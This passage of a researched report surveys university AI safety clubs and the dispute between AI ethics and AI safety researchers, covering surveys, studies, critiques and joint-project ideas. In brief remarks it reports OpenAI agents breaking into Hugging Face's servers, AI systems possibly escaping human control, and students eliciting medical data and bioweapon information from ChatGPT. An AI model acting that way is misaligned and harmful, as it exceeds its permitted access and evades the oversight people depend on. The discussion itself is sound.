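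The student enjoyed this, argued with people all weekend and came away taking the possibility more seriously, but still wanted other dangers to get more attention. In the post, the student calls AI safety "very much localized and hidden from the rest of the world" and describes this as a core problem, but doesn't complain of being misled. A suspicious classmate might also see a club as hidden if it saves its most alarming conversations for a trip out of town.

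A vague definition of AI safety can also hurt the organisers. The founders of the group at the University of British Columbia defined it broadly enough to include bias, misinformation and deepfakes, although they cared most about catastrophe. Most of the people who joined wanted to discuss present-day harms, which led to a "tug-of-war" over the group's purpose. The founders now advise new groups to decide which risks to focus on before they expand.

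### Asking the people who left

Attendance is weak evidence that machine learning students respect a group. Some come for the free dinner, which the British Columbia founders suggested as a reason for their good retention. Others come to learn machine learning or because a friend is going. Students who respect the group may also miss meetings because of exams.

Students who saw a group's advertisement and didn't apply, or who came twice and stopped, are best placed to explain its reputation. None of the groups discussed here appears to have published a survey of them. Effective altruism clubs have the same problem. An organiser at Queen's University in Canada, replying to a comment on *My Working Model of EA Attrition*, said that a single club would struggle to measure why people leave, and suggested that a central body survey organisers about it. But such a survey would collect organisers'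 guesses, and disappointed students are unlikely to be frank with organisers.

Woodside's report on the summer course lists the reasons given by the 41 students who dropped out. Thirteen had personal, family or health reasons, 12 wanted to spend time on other things, eight found the work harder or more time-consuming than expected, and eight had plagiarised. Women were significantly more likely to drop out than men. No category covers students who found the arguments for AI risk unconvincing, though a student with that objection might well have said, to be polite, that they wanted to spend time on other things. The course was also full-time and paid $4,500, so its drop-outs may have little in common with students who stop going to a weekly reading group.

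Surveys can mislead when some participants don't stay to the end. In a technical course at British Columbia, participants rated from one to five how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 people in the first session to 3.69 among 16 in the last. The founders read this as a modest effect at best, but there could have been no effect at all. The average would have risen by the same amount without anyone changing their mind if the 16 had all answered the first survey and the other six had averaged about 2.7 on it. The survey was anonymous, so the organisers couldn't match people's answers to check.

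The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that around 40% of students agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Hinton and Bengio signed. Students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree. Students with a technical background, at least at Harvard, may be more receptive than organisers fear, though people who were already worried about AI may have been more likely to take the class.

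Students also rated Barak's course highly. In the official evaluation by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (Harvard FAS, 2025), 35 students gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. A student club can't take credit for that rating, but it can ask its own participants for feedback. Georgia Tech's group presumably has an email address for everyone who applied in 2025–26, including those who stopped coming, and a short anonymous survey would take an organiser an afternoon.

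## The argument between AI ethics and AI safety researchers

AI ethics researchers already think AI is dangerous. They object to which dangers AI safety researchers emphasise and to who benefits from that emphasis, so an organiser who responds with forecasts of superintelligence will probably make relations worse.

The dispute reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on that paper criticised the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but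 thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published the response as *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The statement attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". In the scenarios that most worry safety researchers, the AI itself often causes the harm, whereas the ethicists blame the company that chose to build the system and the company that chose to use it, both of which regulators could hold responsible today.

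### What the ethicists object to

The best-known complaint is that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from present harms. Gebru meant this when she told Tiku that the conversation had been "hijacked". Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, made the same complaint about the 2023 statement on extinction risk, arguing in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* that hypothetical risks distract the public and regulators from exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes.

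Richards and colleagues suggest that this could happen because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so one alarming topic can crowd out the rest. That is plausible, but it leaves open which topics would get less attention. A front-page story about extinction could displace one about biased mortgage decisions, or one about football. It could also make an editor more interested in AI stories of every kind.

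A separate complaint is that the science is weak. Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, make this complaint in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They describe many publications by AI companies, and by academics with industry funding, as "junk science" that nobody can reproduce. They cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, which outsiders couldn't check because OpenAI would not describe that data. They add that "AI doomers" then use such work as evidence that machines might go rogue.

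The point about secrecy is strong. But Hanna and Bender also wrote that language models cannot reason and are like enormous Magic 8 Balls, and that claim looks much weaker now. The OpenAI agents planned well enough to get into Hugging Face's servers, whether or not a philosopher would call that planning reasoning.

The ethicists also think safety researchers overlook people whom AI already hurts. Hanna and Bender list wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by management software, and the traumatic, badly paid work of labelling toxic material so that chatbots won't repeat it. Margaret Mitchell, another "Stochastic Parrots" author, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Writers concerned with poorer countries raise a related objection. *How could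 the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models, and asks whose livelihood people have in mind when they rank existential risk first.

This objection doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. A safety researcher can correctly reply that a catastrophe would also kill the people Mitchell is worried about, but that doesn't give those people a say in which risk comes first.

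Finally, talk of extinction can serve AI companies. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors and recruits. Hanna and Bender add that such talk helps companies steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They call the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to the White House in 2023 "toothless". Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, went further and blamed the movement for a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Her claim has some merit because, as Tiku noted, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all presented themselves as guarding against dangerous AI while racing to build more advanced systems.

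A warning about the dangers of AI can be true even if the people who give it profit from it. Some people with money in AI also don't welcome the warning. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, complained that such fears would slow the technology down.

Gebru also objects to the movement's intellectual history. She helped popularise the acronym TESCREAL, which groups effective altruism and longtermism with five other movements, including transhumanism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she explains that her main interest was the connection she saw between eugenics and the pursuit of human-level AI. Many safety researchers think the label unfairly lumps together people with different beliefs. A student who joined a reading group to learn about interpretability may never have heard of most of the seven movements.

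### How safety researchers reply

Safety researchers argue that people should work on a severe harm before it happens, because afterwards may be too late. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Tiku's article and to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, refers to the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously.

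This is a good reason not to ignore a small chance of disaster, but it is much less useful to a foundation dividing a budget between a disaster that may never happen and wrongful arrests that are happening now. The argument also works best when the probability is at least roughly known, since anyone can invent a catastrophe and assign it a one per cent chance.

Another reply is Open Philanthropy's argument that present and future harms both come from AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. This is true of a lending algorithm that unintentionally discriminates by race, but not of software that an employer buys to underpay workers, or facial recognition that a government uses to track protesters. Those systems do what their operators want, and aligning them better with their operators would make them worse for everyone else. The argument also leaves out some of the catastrophes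 that student groups warn about, such as an AI helping a terrorist design a pathogen, since that AI would be following its user's instructions.

Open Philanthropy has also compared AI to climate change, arguing that nobody thinks worrying about a large rise in sea levels distracts from the damage extreme weather does today, so worrying about an AI catastrophe need not distract from algorithmic bias. It added that the two concerns can support each other, since some of the same safeguards may work for both.

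The comparison with climate change is weaker than it looks. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions helps with both rising seas and worsening heatwaves, but correcting a biased mortgage model does little to keep a far more capable system under control. Climate scientists also broadly agree about how warming raises sea levels, whereas many AI ethicists don't accept the steps that lead from today's AI to extinction. Even in climate policy, people compete for money, since a city that spends its budget on a sea wall can't also spend it on cooling centres for next summer.

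The analogy does show that two concerns can coexist, and some AI policies would serve both. In TIME in 2023, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan proposed that independent auditors examine AI companies. Audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition, and might one day catch a system that was trying to escape human control. Brauner and Chan also wanted meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, which would help with both wrongly refused loans and concerns about autonomous weapons.

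*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the two concerns more directly, arguing that AI's present effects on society and politics could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds a rogue superintelligence. For example, a society that can't agree on basic facts might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. Someone who accepts this argument has a long-term reason to work on misinformation, but it won't satisfy an ethicist who thinks the present harms of misinformation are reason enough.

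Safety researchers also complain that critics dismiss the risk without arguing against it. Comparing a belief to a religion doesn't show that it is false, and neither does pointing out who profits from it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tries to be fairer to the critics by setting out the distraction argument as a series of premises and testing each one. One premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, and the investment then made people more worried about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, critics would still have to show that this drew attention away from present harms. The paper does concede that technology executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well distract from those harms.

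### Two stereotypes and a real disagreement

The fullest attempt to describe both sides is *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay written after the pause letter. It sketches two stereotypes, which it calls Ethics and Alignment, and then debunks them.

| | Ethics, the stereotype | Alignment, the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Inequality, bias, mistreatment of workers, environmental damage | Human extinction |
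| Nature of the problem | Social | Technical |
| Excitement about recent AI | Unjustified | Justified |
| Who determines what happens | People, who are fully responsible for what they build | People in part, but also economic pressures beyond their control |
| Effective altruism and longtermism | Rejects them | Draws its motivation from them |

Few people fit either column completely. A student could fear extinction, dislike effective altruism and think the problem is mostly political. According to the essay, both communities also worry about competition between companies and the lack of accountability, and both believe technology companies usually don't take ethics seriously.

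According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, the main real disagreement is about uncontrollable AI. People on the alignment side generally think that if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. People on the ethics side think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. This disagreement affects how much money each side thinks the problem deserves, what regulation they consider proportionate, and whether they believe people who talk about rogue AI are sincere.

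This explains much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. If Mitchell came to think there was a 5% chance of losing control of AI, she could still object that wealthy donors were deciding which risks mattered, or that companies were using the danger to sell their products.

Manners matter too. The essay recounts how some alignment researchers went to ethics conferences and asked people there to justify dismissing rogue AI. Such bluntness may be normal among alignment researchers, but it felt like an interrogation to the ethicists and made them distrustful. A student organiser who has spent a year on online forums could easily make the same mistake. According to the essay, some ethicists would also like the other side to concede that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. An organiser could concede this without giving up any belief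 about AI.

The essay is weak evidence of how common these views are, because it reports no survey. It also withholds some references to protect individuals and keep readers from focusing on particular incidents, so readers can't look up who called the ethicists' concerns "dumb" or read the withheld criticisms of bridging the divide. The essay describes those critics as a minority but gives no count.

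### Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third 4,800 in the United States. Participants were randomly assigned to see five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

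Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. Headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently make present harms seem less serious. In the first experiment they made AI seem slightly more capable of causing those harms, though this effect was weaker in the third.

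One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses (adjusted *P* = 0.051). The third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every type of outcome, found no drop. The earlier result may therefore have been due to chance, though a small effect remains possible.

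Across the experiments, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, which suggests that the public has not forgotten about bias and misinformation. However, participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, while the ethicists are worried about months of coverage and how editors, legislators and foundations respond to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against the idea that individuals become distracted, but considers the effects on institutions, funding and regulation unsettled.

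Government actions in late 2023 offer evidence for both sides. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had explained that other international bodies were better placed to handle present harms, but an ethicist could reasonably answer that prime ministers don't usually attend those bodies' meetings.

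In August 2023, about three months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three. Ford's previous grant to the league had been $570,000 over five years. Both organisations could clearly still raise money while extinction was in the news. But foundations take months to approve grants, and nobody knows how much the two would have received if public discussion that spring had focused on facial recognition instead. Funding for both fields could also rise while one grew much faster than the other.

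Neither the experiments nor these grants show whether AI safety takes faculty posts away from AI ethics. A computer science department with one vacancy might hire a specialist in alignment instead of one in fairness. But a donor who cares about AI safety might also fund an extra post, which would not displace a fairness specialist. To find out, someone would have to compare job advertisements and hiring decisions over several years.

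A trade-off over students' time is much easier to imagine, because many safety groups exist to change what students work on. AI ethics loses a researcher if a recruit would otherwise have written a dissertation on discrimination in hiring software, but not if the recruit would have gone to a company to make chatbots more powerful. Groups could get some evidence of this by asking applicants which careers they are considering, and asking again a year later.

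### How separate are the researchers?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from more than 100,000 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their keywords, 2,874 papers were only about safety, 2,959 only about ethics, and 609 about both. They then mapped the connections between the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

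They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. This is strong evidence that people mostly work with others in their own field, as researchers in most fields probably do. But 51% of the authors on the map had used keywords from both fields, so they did not clearly belong to either camp. The overall figure is also higher than the figures for both safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%). An ordinary average could not exceed both, so these mixed authors were presumably counted differently in the overall figure.

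Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. However, the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random. Most of the concentration comes from a few people writing a great many papers.

Another of their tests counts how many pairs of authors are within five steps of each other, where each step joins two people who have written a paper together:

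| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |

If the ethics and safety labels had been shuffled, 21.5% of the pairs with one researcher from each field would have been connected. This is more than actually were, so there is some separation between the fields. But two ethics researchers were slightly less likely to be connected than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher. AI ethics seems to consist of many small circles that have little to do with each other, which makes its distance from AI safety less remarkable.

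Roytburg and Miller's keywords for safety include "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "explainability", "testing" and "validation". Someone who studies why an image classifier fails on blurry photographs could therefore count as a safety researcher without having thought about extinction. This means the map can't show how far apart the people in the public argument are.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) show in *AI Safety for Everyone* that the label "AI safety" covers a broad range of research. They reviewed 383 papers, selected from a November 2023 search of two academic databases and from references in 11 influential papers. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled training examples. Only some of the papers in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues a long engineering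 tradition of making technology reliable, and that equating it with existential risk puts off researchers who could contribute.

The review's method favours this conclusion. Its search terms included words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which would bring in a lot of ordinary engineering. It also left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where much of the argument about extinction takes place. The review shows that many people work on safety for reasons other than the risk of extinction, but it provides little information about the literature that student groups have relied on.

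*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds for a similar view, and against a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. A student group that adopted its definition of AI safety could honestly welcome people who care about bias. The group would still have to choose what to read each week, as the founders at British Columbia discovered.

In a larger study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how the two fields write about each other. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including unreviewed work from 35 labs and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also scored 272 of the papers themselves. Their scores at first agreed only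 moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores.

The study classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns without really connecting them, 59 combined them while addressing the disagreements, and 32 were openly confrontational. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only 1.5% of them were.

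Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, which is too harsh for most of these papers. Researchers writing a technical paper on mislabelled data may have had no reason to mention the politics of AI ethics. The low rate of confrontation is more informative because it suggests that the quarrel in newspapers is unusual among people doing research. However, the study did not cover social media or the forums, where people tend to be ruder than in conference papers.

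Researchers who combined the fields were mostly interested in values. About 31% of their papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. They typically used a technique from safety research, such as training a model on people's preferences, to address a question from ethics, such as whose preferences should count. None of the 59 papers was about making systems robust against attack.

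That leaves some obvious joint projects undone. Researchers have found, for instance, that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. An engineer who measures only toxicity would miss the bias, and an ethicist who finds it may need an engineer's help to fix it. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new professional body, exists partly to bring such people together, but Roytburg and Miller noticed that its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

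## AI ethics and AI safety groups on the same campus

Student groups could try joint projects more easily than researchers who publish at separate conferences, since their members may take the same classes and can meet over dinner. Almost all the organisers polled in 2024 favoured working with a campus ethics club. But published examples of such collaboration from 2025 and 2026 are scarce, and the two best-known groups at Stanford don't appear to have held a joint event.

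### Stanford Critical AI and its "Manyfesto"

Stanford Critical AI launched in March 2026 with a grant from the university's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. Most of its seven co-founders are graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Some of the critics a safety organiser would meet in the group know machine learning. Three co-founders studied computer science at Stanford, and one of these, Adrian Gamarra Lafuente, has published technical papers at two leading machine learning conferences. The others' fields include law, sociology and biology.

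Student work on AI ethics at Stanford began before this group was founded, and slightly before Stanford AI Alignment was. In January 2022, students launched GRACE, a journal of AI ethics research that aimed to promote the work of people underrepresented in the technology industry, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford students launch new AI ethics journal* (2022). Ruth Starkman, a lecturer who mentored the journal, is now one of Critical AI's eight advisers.

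Stanford Critical AI held a workshop in April 2026 to draft its opening statement, which it calls a "Manyfesto" because many people wrote it. The group's *Stanford, are you awake?* complains that "speculative risks such as longtermism, superintelligence, and catastrophic threats" get too much attention. (Longtermism is a moral view, not a risk.) The members want people to look instead at mass surveillance, military uses of AI, the environmental damage from data centres, chatbots that harm children by flattering them, and the exploitation of hidden workers, mostly outside rich countries. They call these harms "strategically buried", which is an odd description of data centres, since newspapers write about them constantly, but fits the people who label data for AI companies much better.

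The members partly blame funders. They list effective altruist groups, alongside AI labs and big technology companies, as funders with "corporate conflicts of interest" whose money shapes what people discuss and what policies they support. The conflict is obvious for an AI lab, but the claim that an effective altruist foundation has a corporate interest needs evidence, and the Manyfesto includes no amounts, named donors or examples.

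Only a small part of the text is about effective altruism. The members criticise AI companies for presenting the technology's course as inevitable, and Stanford for helping to create Silicon Valley and its way of thinking. They also bring up the university's history of eugenics and its location on land taken from Indigenous people. They admit that their group exists within an institution "deeply entangled with the AI industry".

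Their proposals are less radical than their language suggests. They reject a ban or a moratorium, and want governments to treat AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, aviation or the internet, with separate rules for each sector and humans in control. They consider safety tests useful if the tests address the right social problems and companies also face mandatory rules. In aviation, one of their models, regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and many safety researchers would welcome a similar standard for AI companies.

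The Manyfesto predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident makes it harder to call the loss of control over AI purely speculative. A member of Critical AI could reply that a company failed to control its own product, which is the kind of failure ordinary regulation exists to deal with.

Eighty-six people have signed, and about a quarter of them give a current Stanford affiliation. Only two of the group's eight advisers have signed: Angèle Christin, who studies the social effects of algorithms, and Terry Winograd, an emeritus professor of computer science. The other six may not agree with every line.

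### Is there a dispute with Stanford AI Alignment?

The Manyfesto doesn't name Stanford AI Alignment. Its members might well feel that the criticism applies to them, since the group grew out of an effective altruism club and focuses on catastrophic risk. But the group does not seem to have published a reply, and there is no public evidence of a quarrel between the two groups. Critical AI invites disagreement through an online form, so someone could have replied privately.

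There is no public evidence of cooperation either. Stanford Critical AI's *Upcoming & Past Events* has six entries for 2026, including a research pitch night, a book talk on "tech oligarchy" and a documentary screening with dinner. None mentions the safety group.

The two groups are closer socially than this suggests. In 2025–26, Critical AI's co-founder Sacha Alanoca helped lead the Stanford affinity group on global AI governance, and Christin was its faculty sponsor. Stanford HAI also lists Anka Reuel, who had co-written a paper with Mukobi and Lamparth, as a leader of the affinity group. Reuel doesn't appear to belong to either of the two groups, but knows people on both sides and has worked on a project that covered both present harms and long-term risks.

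Members of Stanford AI Alignment have also worked with critics of effective altruism. Fidutam, a civil society group that put its membership at over 1,500, wrote to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in 2023. In its *AI Insight Forum Statement*, Fidutam complained that effective altruists divert support from groups that fight algorithmic injustice, and called the choice between near-term and long-term risks a "false choice". It also announced that it had appointed members of Stanford AI Alignment to its AI task force. The statement doesn't describe what they did there, so it shows only that both sides were willing to be associated with each other.

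### Clubs with both subjects in their names

A single club could avoid the problem by covering safety and ethics together. The University of Arizona's Safety, Alignment, Future, & Ethics of AI club (SAFEAI) has the broadest name of any group discussed here, and its stated focus on "reducing catastrophic and societal risks" leaves room for both subjects. But the rest of its mission is typical of a safety group, covering technical safety, governance and help with careers in AI safety. The club mentions ethics only when expressing a general hope that people will use AI ethically.

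SAFEAI's page shows no activities, so they can't settle the matter. The section on membership benefits still contains the template's instruction to fill it in. A separate sign-up page lists the group as "Group Not Registered Yet".

Ben Shar, a first-year finance student, started the University of Louisville's AI Safety and Ethics Foundation in autumn 2024 under the name AI Ethics. Shar had already set up a nonprofit initiative on actors' rights over the use of AI, a typical concern of AI ethics. But in *AI Accountability* (University of Louisville, 2025), Shar justified the new club by comparing AI's dangers to those of nuclear weapons and climate change.

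Most of what followed was about safety. Shar and Severin Field, the doctoral student who ran the 2025 survey of AI experts' disagreements, went to Washington for an event run by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. According to the University of Louisville's *From Campus to Capitol* (2025), they presented "What Experts Say About Catastrophic Risks" to congressional staff and legislators. Shar said the median researcher put the chance of extinction at 10%, which is the higher of the two medians from the AI Impacts survey.

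Shar also helped to organise a day of workshops at around 20 colleges, with a demonstration of phishing, voice cloning, deepfakes and political manipulation. These topics would interest an ethics student, and they don't depend on any forecast. A workshop on Shar's own campus had a narrower agenda. AI Safety Awareness Group Louisville's *AI Safety Workshop at the University of Louisville* advertised sessions on AI progress, failures, safety and forecasting, with nothing specifically on bias, labour or surveillance. These events covered less ethics than the foundation's name suggests, though a club's weekly discussions may differ from the events it publicises.

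Other safety groups have widened their aims without changing their names. UC San Diego lists an alignment group, created in September 2025, that wants to address the "full range of AI risks" and bring in social scientists. AI Safety USC, at the University of Southern California, wants to "foster collaboration between technology and ethics", according to its *About Us* page. But it defines AI safety as making sure that systems follow human instructions without causing unintended harm, which leaves open the ethical question of whose instructions they should follow.

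The best-documented case of a combined approach going wrong occurred within a single club at the University of British Columbia. Its founders thought that students at the socially liberal university joined partly because the club welcomed concerns about bias and fairness. They recall in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that the members most worried about extinction were then "consistently outnumbered". The club also held open discussions every two weeks on topics participants suggested, but struggled to keep people with such different views on the same subject. The founders now recommend socials instead.

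One activity at the club's launch did work well. Organisers read out a statement, such as "I am hopeful about the development of AI", and people stood along a line from "agree" to "disagree" and talked to whoever was near them. A joint event could easily use the same activity, because people can discuss a disagreement without having to settle it.

### Meetings between the two sides

The most ambitious attempt to bring the fields together at Stanford was a two-day workshop in November 2023. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, helped organise it, and the McCoy centre, which later funded Critical AI, co-hosted it. The participants were researchers from universities and from companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the workshop is evidence that academics can work together but not that student clubs do.

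Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe a talk in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT used a standard safety argument to reach a conclusion that ethicists would like. The original argument, which Hadfield-Menell developed with Simon Zhuang, is about a system that pursues an incomplete version of someone's goals. For example, a video app that maximises viewing time and takes no account of sleep will keep people up late, because they can watch more if they sleep less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, under certain assumptions, such a system eventually makes things arbitrarily bad by the person's own standards.

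Hadfield-Menell then applied the argument to neglected people instead of neglected goals. If each person cares about something different and the designers ignore what one of them cares about, the same mathematics implies that this person will end up worse off than before. Someone who accepts the argument for worrying about misaligned AI therefore has a reason to include more people in designing AI. Members of the audience pointed out that the proof treats the things people care about as independent of each other. If they overlap, a system that helps one person may also help someone its designers forgot.

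Two companies presented attempts at this kind of inclusion:

- Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's rules and showed slightly less bias. The audience worried that keeping only the rules with broad support would favour majorities.
- Google DeepMind held focus groups with people from four marginalised groups in the United States and turned their discussions into rules for a model. These differed in important ways from the rules that developers had written. The audience asked whether an AI company should be running such a process, particularly when its researchers wrote the final rules.

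Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA gave a more critical talk on how closely AI safety is tied to effective altruism. In the discussion, Ahmed suggested that AI ethics researchers could learn from how well the safety community organises itself.

Lazar and others planned further events, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who spoke at the workshop, later contributed to a research agenda with people from both technical and policy backgrounds. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges past conflict over priorities but finds "significant overlap" in what the two sides want from AI.

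Universities have since held events that cover both AI ethics and AI safety. Boaz Barak, who taught Harvard's safety course, joined the university's *SEAS Dean's Dialogue*, a panel on the technical, ethical and social stakes of alignment. In June 2026, Stanford's *Conference on Ethics and Agentic AI* (2026) included among its questions whether AI agents could threaten humanity, a subject Critical AI would consider overexposed.

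Student groups have done less. Georgia Tech's safety organisers spoke on a panel about ethical AI that led to conversations with faculty, but *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* doesn't mention any later project with an ethics group. They ran a crisis simulation for faculty with another student club, but that club was Model UN. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* describes professors playing governments and AI companies during a bioattack, cyberattacks and rising international tension.

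### What gets in the way

Stanford's two groups offer students different things:

| | Stanford AI Alignment | Stanford Critical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplines | Planned to recruit from engineering, policy, social science, entrepreneurship and communication | Computer science, communication, law, sociology, education, arts and humanities |
| Readings | Planned to use standard courses on technical alignment or AI governance | Cites Narayanan and Kapoor on "normal technology", and critics such as Lucy Suchman and Karen Hao |
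| Money | Planned to seek outside grants for food, books, travel and pay | Launched with a grant from a Stanford ethics centre |
| Careers | Aims to place students in AI safety jobs | Offers research groups and advocacy, with no stated career programme |
| Commitments | Planned to look for altruism, responsibility and a focus on safety | Opposes the concentration of corporate power |

Mukobi's *The Tree of Life* describes the safety group's plans as of 2022, some of which are probably out of date. The group has kept its emphasis on careers. On its Effective Altruism Forum page, Stanford AI Alignment describes its mission as accelerating students into "highly-impactful careers in AI safety", along with building a community and doing research.

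Disciplines shouldn't be much of an obstacle, since both groups want a mix of them. Readings are harder to share. The summer 2026 course at MIT AI Alignment starts with the basics of machine learning, then moves straight to forecasts of progress towards artificial general intelligence. Members of Critical AI would probably spend the whole forecasting session disputing its premise, which they might enjoy but a beginner who had come to learn how AI systems work would not.

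Careers and money would cause more trouble. A safety group might invite an Anthropic researcher to dinner so that students can ask about jobs. A member of Critical AI might see the same dinner as a company recruiting on campus, with an effective altruist foundation paying for the food. Each group could pay its own costs, or they could ask a university centre to host, but neither arrangement would resolve the objection to the company's presence.

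Critical AI is also more political than an ethics club has to be. Cal Poly Pomona's *AI Ethics and Policy Club* promises discussions, guest speakers and collaborative projects to students from every discipline, and it takes no public position on effective altruism. A safety group on that campus could probably propose a joint talk without having to discuss its funders first.

### Projects that avoid the argument

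Testing an AI product together is probably the easiest project to agree on, because students can share the work without agreeing on which harm is worst. The Georgia Tech group's demonstration for congressional staff came close to this. The students got ChatGPT to reveal sensitive medical data and information about biological weapons, which would concern both privacy campaigners and biosecurity experts.

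Flattery by chatbots would make another good subject. Critical AI lists it among the harms that deserve more attention, and an alignment researcher can study it as a case of a system learning to please people instead of helping them. Stanford's affinity group on cognitive security, which students could join without belonging to a safety or ethics group, has already worked on a related problem, people relying on AI so heavily that they lose their own judgement. Stanford HAI reports that the group recruited more than 20 students to run technical studies, interview education experts and write policy recommendations, and that it presented the results at a machine learning conference and a neuroethics conference.

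In a joint written comment to a government agency, the groups can leave out whatever they disagree about. Transparency would be a promising topic. At the 2023 workshop, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford presented an index that scores AI companies on 100 indicators, from the labour behind a model to its risks and effects on users. None of the companies had disclosed what effects its main model had once people were using it. An ethics group could ask for that information to look for discrimination, and a safety group could ask for it to look for dangerous misuse. The groups would return to their old argument if the agency asked them for a single top priority.

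Students can also attend each other's events. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society invited Bay Area students to present original research at *TETHICON 2026* (2026), a one-day conference on technology's influence on society, including policy and privacy. A member of Stanford AI Alignment with a project on privacy or AI policy could present it there and get feedback from ethics students.

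## Outside money and the groups' independence

Stanford Critical AI accused effective altruist funders of shaping what people discuss, but it named no donors or amounts. Two newspaper investigations in 2023 had already reported some donors and amounts. They showed that one foundation was paying for a large share of student organising on AI safety, but not that it told students what to think.

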